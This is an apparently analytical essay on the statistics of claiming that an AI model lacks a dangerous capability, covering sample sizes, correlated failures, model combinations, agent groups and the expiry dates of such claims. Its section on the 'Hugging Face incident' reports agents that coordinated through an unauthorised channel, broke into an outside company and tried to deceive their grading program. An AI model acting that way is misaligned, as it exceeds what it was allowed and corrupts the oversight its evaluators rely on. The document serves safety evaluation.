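The bound tells a developer what a finished test has shown, but to plan a test, the developer has to choose the success rate it wants to rule out. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats ruling out a rate as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at least as high as some threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be very unlikely at the threshold rate.

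To show that a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, with the usual 5 per cent risk of error, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. She could also allow one success if she planned for 473 attempts. A single success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, but not the claim that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer should decide beforehand which claim it is making.

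A test's *power* is its chance of supporting the claim when the claim is true. If the model's true rate is 0.1 per cent, it has a 74 per cent chance of failing all 299 attempts. At 0.5 per cent, the claim is still true, but the chance falls to 22 per cent. With sixty attempts, no result could support the claim, because a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would fail all sixty more often than not.

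Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't name these evaluations. A reader can make the same check on any result published with a threshold and a number of attempts, but developers often leave out the numbers. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

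Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A developer who claims that a new model is no more capable than one already on sale also needs a lot of data when successes are rare.

Testers can make fewer attempts by using a *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester picks a dangerous success rate, say 5 per cent, and a harmless one, say 0.5 per cent. After each attempt, she divides the probability of the results so far at the dangerous rate by their probability at the harmless rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 0.955, and each success multiplies it by ten. If the ratio falls to 0.05, she concludes that the success rate is below 5 per cent, and if it rises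 to 20, she treats the ability as present.

A model that never succeeds passes the sequential test after 65 attempts, and one success raises this to 116. A fixed test that allows one success always takes 93 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential method needs up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average when the model lacks the capability. The tester must choose the stopping rule in advance. If she plans a fixed test, sees a success, and then adds attempts until the model passes, she will clear dangerous models more than 5 per cent of the time.

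Testing many capabilities also raises the risk of error. An inability argument may need to show only that the model lacks one bottleneck ability, so a developer might test ten and rely on whichever one the model seems to lack. If the model had all ten abilities at exactly the threshold rate, ten independent tests would have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly indicating that it lacked at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which raises the required number of failures from 299 to 528 for each of the ten abilities. The Simes correction is less strict but depends on how the results are related.

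A developer who needs all ten abilities to be absent, and who drops the claim if any test goes badly, doesn't need a correction. If the model has even one of the abilities, the developer keeps the claim only if the test for that ability misses it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

### Uncertainty over attempts and over tasks

So far, the calculation has treated the sixty failures as independent, but they came from only six exercises. If the model never learned a trick that one exercise requires, it will probably fail that exercise all ten times, and the later failures add little evidence.

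Statisticians allow for correlation between attempts on the same task by dividing the number of attempts by a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation. With ten attempts per exercise and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The sixty attempts then provide about as much evidence as eleven independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 4.9 per cent to about 24 per cent. Kaur, who uses this correction for prompts written from the same template, calls it a first-order heuristic and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

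If the model either always or never solves a given exercise, the correlation is 1 and the company has only six independent results. The upper bound is then 39 per cent, and running each exercise ten thousand times would not lower it.

The company should therefore report two kinds of uncertainty. Ten failures on one exercise are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent on it. Even if the model can't do any of the six exercises, it might still be able to do up to 39 per cent of all exercises of that kind. More runs of the same exercises reduce only the first figure. To bring the second below 5 per cent, the company would need to test the model on 59 different exercises and see it fail them all.

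Even this assumes that the exercises are a random sample of the attacks that matter. In practice, staff choose exercises they know how to build and mark. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless something links the test prompts to the prompts people will use. Dangerous requests could be common in real use but almost absent from the test.

Attackers also choose their tasks. Suppose the model could break into 5 per cent of water utilities. An attacker who doesn't care which one he enters could try fifty and would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that the model can break into. A low average success rate is therefore much better evidence that a particular utility is safe than that the country is.

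Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. They find that when tests span several environments, the number of samples required depends on a statistical measure of how widely the environments vary. The developer has to define the family first, and the guarantee wouldn't cover an attack from outside it.

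Deciding what counts as one attempt can also be difficult. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first revealed. Counting every message as a trial would make the evidence look up to a hundred times larger than it is.

What a result means depends on whether it counts prompts or responses, as Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows. The company took five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. From this, Kaur calculates that between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of such prompts would produce one. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

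### Learning more from each failed run

If testers count only successes, a model that fails at the first command scores the same as one that fails just short of the flag. Testers can learn more from the same runs by giving partial credit for each step. In a method that Phuong and others published in 2024, testers divide a task into ordered milestones. They start the model at each milestone, with the earlier steps already done, and measure how often it passes that milestone.

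If a model passes four milestones 50, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, multiplying these rates gives a 0.3 per cent chance of completing the whole task. There is an 84 per cent chance that sixty full runs would all fail, so counting only completed runs would probably miss an ability that the milestones reveal.

As with the steps of an attack, multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate still holds when the model has done the earlier steps itself. A model with muddled notes from earlier steps may do worse than one given a clean starting point. A model that learned something useful in those steps may do better, in which case a developer relying on the multiplied figure would underestimate its chance of success.

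Failure at every milestone is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability, but how much it proves depends on whether an attacker keeps his progress after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has failed ten times at each of four milestones. It calculates how many further attempts can be made while the chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as an attempt.

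- If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts by their formula, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation.
- If he keeps every milestone he has passed, it covers only 10.

At that level of confidence, the model could still have almost a 9 per cent chance of passing each milestone. An attacker who has to start again after each failure, such as a hacker whom the defenders throw off the network after every mistake, needs four successes in a row, which is very unlikely. An attacker who keeps his progress needs only four successes in total, and a hacker who keeps a hidden way back into the network is closer to this case.

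The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't skip a milestone or take another route, and if his chance of reaching each milestone is never higher than it was in the test, whatever he and the model have learned since. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the test and real use the "transport assumption" and note that the test doesn't check it.

Testers can also study how success grows with repeated attempts at the same task, but the average success rate across tasks is a poor guide to this. If a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time on every task in a set, it will solve about 63 per cent of them when given a hundred attempts at each. If it succeeds 10 per cent of the time on one task in ten and never on the others, its average is also 1 per cent, but it will solve only 10 per cent of the tasks with the same number of attempts. Testers therefore need a rate for each task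 to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such rates to predict events too rare to appear in a test. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest tend to grow in a regular way with the number of prompts.

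To make a forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). Among the most dangerous prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From 1,000 prompts, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be.

Researchers tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sizes of test, the method underestimated the figure for the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

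The method has three limits that matter for inability claims. It assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to what they see. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Most of their experiments concerned harmful information that the model could give but usually withheld, which is different from being unable to do a task.

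The method also needs some probabilities above zero, because a prompt that never works has no finite score. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by calculating the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence, even if it never wrote it. This doesn't work for a break-in that takes thousands of steps, because there is no single sentence to check. If the model fails every run, the testers have nothing to extrapolate from unless they measure its success on milestones or easier tasks.

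### What software engineers learned about very low rates

Engineers faced the same difficulty when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

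In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

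Repairing the software during testing didn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had fallen as its developers removed errors, and extrapolated the trend to the required failure rate. To reach it, the developers would have had to remove 23 errors, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Engineers still use statistical tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends them for its most demanding class of software, but also states that they can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

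The same arithmetic applies to an inability argument, where the feared event is a success by the model. Suppose any success would cause the catastrophe and attackers will make a hundred attempts in all. To meet the example limit of 0.1 per cent from Clymer and colleagues, a developer would need to see the model fail about 300,000 times in a row. The stricter limit that Buhl and colleagues sketch, one in ten million per year, would require about 3 billion failures in a row if attackers made a hundred attempts each year. Tests alone could perhaps show that a model meets the first limit for a cheap automated task, but not the second.

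The rest of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini describe how an observer's belief before a test combines with the result. An observer who starts with no idea how reliable the software is, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. The same formula, applied roughly to the water-utility model's sixty failures, gives the data analyst about a 62 per cent chance of at least one success in his hundred attempts. This is an estimate, so it is lower than the worst case of 99 per cent, but it is still too high to reassure the utility.

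A strong prior belief could change the answer, but the developer would have to justify it. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants software with an even chance of running for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the software meets her target, she essentially has to believe that it does before she starts testing.

A good track record adds less confidence in a new product than people might expect. If n earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 per cent after ten successes. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is especially doubtful for AI models, since companies usually build a new model to do things its predecessors couldn't. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without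 failures raised confidence, but not dramatically.

Engineers in other fields gain confidence in a product by testing it under more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini thought this rarely worked for software, because software seldom has a measurable stress that makes failure steadily more likely. In inability tests, the difficulty of the task is closer to such a stress. If the model also failed the easier versions that Clymer and colleagues suggest, this would add to the evidence from the sixty failures, though less so if the model's skills are uneven.

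The trial run that METR suggests on a model with known abilities (a *positive control* in statistics) can also show how much a failure should change a reviewer's mind. In an example from Kaur, a procedure gives a positive result for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A negative result is then nine times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. After a negative result, a reviewer who began with a 50 per cent estimate of the chance of danger should lower it to 10 per cent, while one who began at 90 per cent should still put it at 50 per cent.

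Kaur writes that companies often build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability. Without that figure, a reviewer can't tell how strongly a negative result suggests that a model lacks the ability.

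## Checking what the model can do with tools, other models and many copies

The calculations so far concern one model in one set-up, but an attacker can give the model tools or a memory, work alongside it, pair it with a model that has different strengths, or run many copies that share their findings. The larger system may have dangerous capabilities that the model alone lacks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a standard test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

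Developers don't always specify which system an inability claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found it unclear whether Google DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. The paper also found it unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

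### Combinations of models

Suppose a route to harm has two necessary steps. Model A completes the first step 90 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time, while model B does the reverse. With either model alone, an attacker has at most a 2 per cent chance of completing the route. With both, he can use the better model for each step, and if the steps are independent, his chance is 81 per cent. To calculate an upper bound on his chance of success, the developer needs to know how well the best model available to the attacker can do on each step.

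*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated a similar effect with real models. One task was to write a working program with a particular security flaw, and the researchers tried 300 versions of it. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with published weights, succeeded about 3 per cent of the time at best. Together, the two models succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Replacing either model with a stronger one generally raised the success rate. GPT-4 marked the programs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

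This experiment is stronger evidence against relying on refusals than against inability claims. Claude 3 Opus failed because it refused, whereas Llama 2 usually failed because it lacked the skill. To support an inability claim, the developer would have needed to test a version of Claude that didn't refuse, and that version might have succeeded alone. The experiment didn't show what happens when two compliant models lack different skills, which is the case that matters most for an inability argument.

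Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models while a model is in use, because any new release could create a dangerous pairing. One company's release could therefore make another company's inability claim false.

### Groups of agents

Jones and colleagues treated several copies of one model as equivalent to a single model, because the copies have the same strengths and an attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. But copies can divide up work, specialise and learn from each other.

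In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and built their own tools. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Copies working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists.

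The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it could search anywhere in the code, while they had to search particular parts. Roughly half the flaws it found were outside those parts. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic considered the number of flaws found per token comparable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can find different flaws than that it is more efficient.

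A group may also do better only because it uses more computing power. Anthropic reported that a group led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single copy by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the group used 3.75 times as many tokens. Whether the gain comes from cooperation or from extra spending matters to a company deciding how to use a fixed budget. For an inability claim, the developer needs to know what the group can do with the attacker's budget, whatever the source of the gain.

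Groups can also do worse than individuals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and some agents had facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from extra agents on parallel work, but small gains or losses on sequential work.

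*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents and groups in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. It found that once a single agent does well enough on a task, extra agents are unlikely to help. When checked on two software tests, this rule correctly predicted for 94 per cent of configurations whether a group would help.

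This finding does little to support an inability argument, because such an argument concerns tasks that a single copy does badly. Its performance on those tasks is likely to be below the level at which extra agents stop helping. The developer should therefore test both a single copy and a group, and base the argument on whichever performs better.

Models can also behave differently in groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's rules for the model's behaviour less closely. For Claude Opus 4.1, about 78 per cent of the difference in rule-following on the consultancy tasks remained after the researchers excluded refusals. A developer who drops an inability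 claim and argues instead that the model behaves well would need to test that claim on groups too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised message board, over 70,000 in all. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data.

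METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to faulty exercises. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to deceive the program that marked their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated.

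The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of them to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the rest useful information. A lone agent couldn't have done this, because it would have had no attempt left in which to use what it learned.

METR judged that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone, but said this is hard to know without more experiments, since some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to deceive the marking program. The incident shows that a large group can carry out a complex attack, but it doesn't show how much less one agent would have achieved with the same total budget.

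About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a combination of very different models can't easily explain what the group achieved. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model themselves. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

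The incident also shows a problem with counting failures. Agents that exchange messages may all follow the same mistaken idea, so their failures are not independent. Agents can also build on steps that others complete, so the group can keep its progress when one agent fails, like an attacker who doesn't have to start over after a mistake.

### Repairing the claim

The developer can begin by stating the *system boundary*, which separates what the claim covers from what it leaves out. The water-utility company could add that its claim covers the model used with any other model the attacker could obtain, and with as many communicating copies as he could afford. The data analyst could afford about a hundred copies.

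A business that builds a product on the model may draw a different boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives the example of a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company would benefit from having the model's safety case to include in its own, but developers don't currently supply these.

The developer then has to test the strongest realistic combination within the boundary. With ten other models available, there are 1,023 ways to combine one or more of them with the developer's own, so testing them all is impractical. The developer can save effort by starting with the bottleneck its own model can't pass and checking whether any other available model can. If one can, the developer should test that pair on the whole route. If none can, the developer still has to test whether several models or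 copies could pass the bottleneck together.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be used and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, because problems between agents can take time to appear. Given the Hugging Face incident, the developer should also check that this environment contains the agents.

These tests use many tokens because a whole group's run counts as only one trial. To rule out a success rate above 5 per cent, the developer would need to see 59 independent groups fail. If each group used as many tokens as Anthropic's group of 45, the total would be about 1.6 billion.

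If the combined system passes, the developer can restrict the deployment, for example by limiting how many copies each customer can run or by withholding certain tools. The claim then becomes partly a control argument.

### When others already offer the same ability

A developer may instead argue that a model adds little to what people can already do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines *marginal risk* as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and finds that developers choose different baselines. Some compare the new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

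Wallace and colleagues used this argument for gpt-oss, comparing it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most of the biological tests, at least one of these models matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss got without its extra training and web browser. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable, and the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available.

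This comparison helps to estimate what one release would change. If a model only repeats information that anyone can easily find, withholding the model prevents little harm. But if a developer justifies a release by saying that rival models can already help someone make a weapon, then its own model, being equally capable, can presumably help too. This argument limits the developer's share of the risk, but it isn't an inability argument, because the developer has to accept that its model has the dangerous capability.

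The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success without AI, and each new model makes his chance a tenth higher than it was with the best model already available. If ten developers each released one model, each could call its own contribution small, but the attacker's chance would end up at 5.2 per cent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism of Microsoft's framework, which considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Microsoft's assessment therefore depends partly on how much risk other companies accept.

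Comparing models one at a time can also miss what they can do together. In the two-step example, model B is no better than model A at completing the whole route. If A is already available, B's developer might conclude that releasing B adds no risk, although using both models would raise the attacker's chance of success from 2 to 81 per cent. The right comparison is between everything available with the new model and everything available without it.

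A comparison that is sound when a model is released may not hold later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm an open-weight model might later cause, partly because people can fine-tune it. The baseline can also change. If a competitor withdraws its model or improves its safeguards, an open-weight model that once added little to what was already available could become the easiest way to get the same help.

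An uplift trial measures different things depending on what the control group is allowed to use. If the control group has a rival chatbot, the trial measures what the new model adds to existing AI. To support an inability claim, the developer needs a control group without AI, because a trial comparing two equally dangerous chatbots would show no difference.

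## Setting the margin and the date on which the claim expires

A test result shows what a model could not do on the day of the test, but an inability claim covers the weeks or months that follow, so the margin between the result and the threshold has to allow for changes in that time. People improve a released model with better prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training (*post-release enhancement*). Meanwhile, developers train new models that are more capable from the start.

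### Which changes each deployment must allow for

A company that runs a model on its own servers mainly has to allow for enhancement, because each new model gets its own safety case. The margin must cover the time until the next test, plus the time the company would need to notice a problem and withdraw the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) suggest that a smaller margin may be enough if the company monitors how customers use the model and stops risky enhancements.

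A developer who publishes the weights can't withdraw the model or see what people do with it. The margin therefore has to cover every enhancement anyone finds for as long as copies exist. OpenAI tried some of these enhancements in its worst-case training of gpt-oss before release, but it couldn't include methods nobody had invented yet. A company whose weights are stolen is in the same position, so a company with weak security also needs a larger margin.

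New models can also make an old published model more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in many subjects, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took ten times as much computing power to train. This method needs a stronger model to supply the answers, so it can't improve the best model. But every published model eventually falls behind, and an attacker might prefer an improved old model to a newer one with safeguards.

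Some claims cover models that don't exist yet. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind assumes in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below the company's alert level, models the company develops before the next regular test will stay below the threshold. The margin then has to cover the growth in capability from one model to the next.

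### How much enhancement adds

Davidson and colleagues compare enhancements that help with different tasks by converting each into a *compute-equivalent gain*. They estimate the computing power C′ needed to train an unenhanced model that matches the score of an enhanced model trained with computing power C. The gain is C′/C.

For example, a better way of choosing among candidate answers raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 52% to 60%. A model trained with about 200 times as much computing power scored 72% without it, 20 points above the first model's original score. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computing power, the 8-point gain is equivalent to training with 200^(8/20), or about eight, times as much computing power.

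Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning they required usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The computing power used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000.

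Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have chosen tests that suited their methods. On some tests, extra training barely raises the score, so any improvement looks enormous. For one mathematics test, the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which is too high to believe. The gains from several enhancements probably don't multiply, and nobody knew whether the total had a limit. The survey therefore shows that cheap enhancements can produce large gains, but a developer can't use it to work out how large a margin to leave.

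METR (2024) measured some gains directly by testing agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks that did not focus on dangerous abilities. The success rate was about 5 per cent with the raw model and about 30 per cent after OpenAI's further training, an improvement comparable to moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the rate to 38 per cent, but this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

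These results suggest that a developer who tests a raw model needs a much larger margin than one who tests a well-trained model with a good scaffold. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

Newer results vary. In preliminary tests in November 2025, METR found that two other scaffolds for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including the one OpenAI built for its coding models, did worse than METR's own. Letting the model use more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. But on AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget alone let leading models complete tasks about seven times as long. A developer therefore can't assume that gains on ordinary software tasks will match gains on the dangerous ones.

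Enhancements that nobody has invented yet are even harder to allow for. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict the size of these gains for uses such as risk assessments, but warned that their work contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work".

### Early-warning levels and retesting intervals

Many developers build in a margin by setting an *early-warning level*, a test result that prompts them to act and is lower than the threshold itself. They set it low enough that a model scoring below it should not reach the threshold before the next test. The longer the interval between tests, the lower the level has to be.

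In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The compute interval leads to earlier tests when a company scales up quickly. The time interval matters because it catches improvements that need little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single such improvement can raise performance on some tasks more than a sixfold increase in training compute would.

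Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind instead does a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release, and of a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The company may also test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is so fast that the margin is no longer adequate.

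When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if new evidence shows that the old threshold was too cautious. But a company that wants to release a product could also move the threshold each time a model reaches it, so a reviewer should ask what new evidence supported each change.

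Another way to add a margin is to lower the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic's policy was to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts. If the model passed at least half the tasks, Anthropic treated it as having reached the evaluation threshold.

The best way to justify the size of the margin is to compare the testers' effort with other people's. Google DeepMind thinks outsiders may work much harder than its testers to bring out dangerous abilities, so it wants its tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for automating AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than it does. This supports a smaller margin for abilities the testers missed, but the company still has to allow for its own future progress.

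Figures such as 10 per cent and sixfold are harder to justify. Anthropic presented its pass marks as conservative, but whether they were conservative enough depends on how fast enhancements improve. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed that rate among the things researchers still had to measure.

### Calculating an expiry date

If capability grows at a steady rate, a developer can convert the margin into the time left before the claim expires. METR measures capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. A task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it, which METR records or estimates. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

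In November 2025, METR used this measure to make a claim with an end date. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then simulated many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and took the result that only one simulation in forty exceeded. It started the trend before the model's release because OpenAI might already have been using similar models internally. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR believed that most reasonable ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours.

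METR judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon still couldn't speed up AI research tenfold or support itself while people tried to shut it down. It concluded that, if the trend held, further development at OpenAI would pose a low risk of these harms for six months.

The judgement about 20 hours relied on experience of AI agents doing worse in messy real settings than on tests, and on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified. METR couldn't rule out a breakthrough that broke the trend, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Another company had therefore come close to METR's worst case for OpenAI two months early, though the comparison is rough because METR had updated its tasks by then.

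Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 12 hours and has set its threshold at 40. With a measured horizon M, a threshold T and a doubling time D, the time left is

D × log₂(T/M)

The margin here is log₂(40/12), or 1.74 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the developer's new models would reach the threshold in about seven months. If the testing underestimated the horizon by a factor of two, the true horizon is 24 hours and only about three months remain. An underestimate of that size shortens the remaining time by one doubling time, however large the margin. Such an error is plausible, because METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went up to 5 hours 50 minutes, more than twice its estimate.

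| Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to 40 | If testing missed a factor of two | Time from 12 hours to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5 months | 2 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 months | 7 months | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 7 months | 12 months | 5 months | 13 weeks |

METR's seven-month figure covers the longest period, and its four-month figure comes from more recent models in the same study. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for models released since 2024. Metavert reports a rate of 129 days for models since 2023, after METR corrected a modelling error in March 2026. For an inability claim, a developer should use the fastest rate the evidence reasonably supports, because an expiry date set too late is more dangerous than one set too early.

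These rates describe successive new models, so they don't measure how fast one released model will improve. For a released model, the developer has to compare the margin with the gain it expects from enhancement. A margin from 12 hours to 40 is a factor of 3.3, so a sevenfold gain like the one on AISI's cyber tasks would use it up unless the developer had already tested the model with a large token budget.

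The same arithmetic gives an early-warning level. If the developer tests every three months and the horizon doubles every 89 days, the level can be no higher than about 20 hours. If the tests might also underestimate the horizon by a factor of two, the level can be no higher than about 10 hours, and the model with a 12-hour horizon has already passed it.

METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. At a four-month doubling time, the developer's models would pass 16 hours in about seven weeks. After that, the developer might not be able to tell a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one. It would need longer tasks to check its seven-month forecast or renew the claim.

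A model with a 12-hour horizon sometimes completes much longer tasks, so the threshold also needs care. METR expects a model to complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon. If the success curve is symmetrical, the model in the example would already complete about 23 per cent of 40-hour tasks. An attacker who needs only one success wouldn't have to wait for the horizon to reach 40 hours, so if a 40-hour task would be dangerous, the threshold has to be much lower.

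On the same curve, a model that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks succeeds 10 per cent of the time at tasks of about 108 hours. Counting 10 per cent as a pass, as Anthropic did in 2023, rather than 50 per cent would therefore add a roughly ninefold margin. This conversion is rough because it extends METR's curve far beyond the tasks METR can measure reliably.

The developer also has to start retesting well before the expiry date. If a new round of tests takes six weeks and safeguards take two months to build, a developer with a seven-month claim has to start within three and a half months. If the original tests underestimated the models' capabilities by a factor of two, the models would reach the threshold before then.

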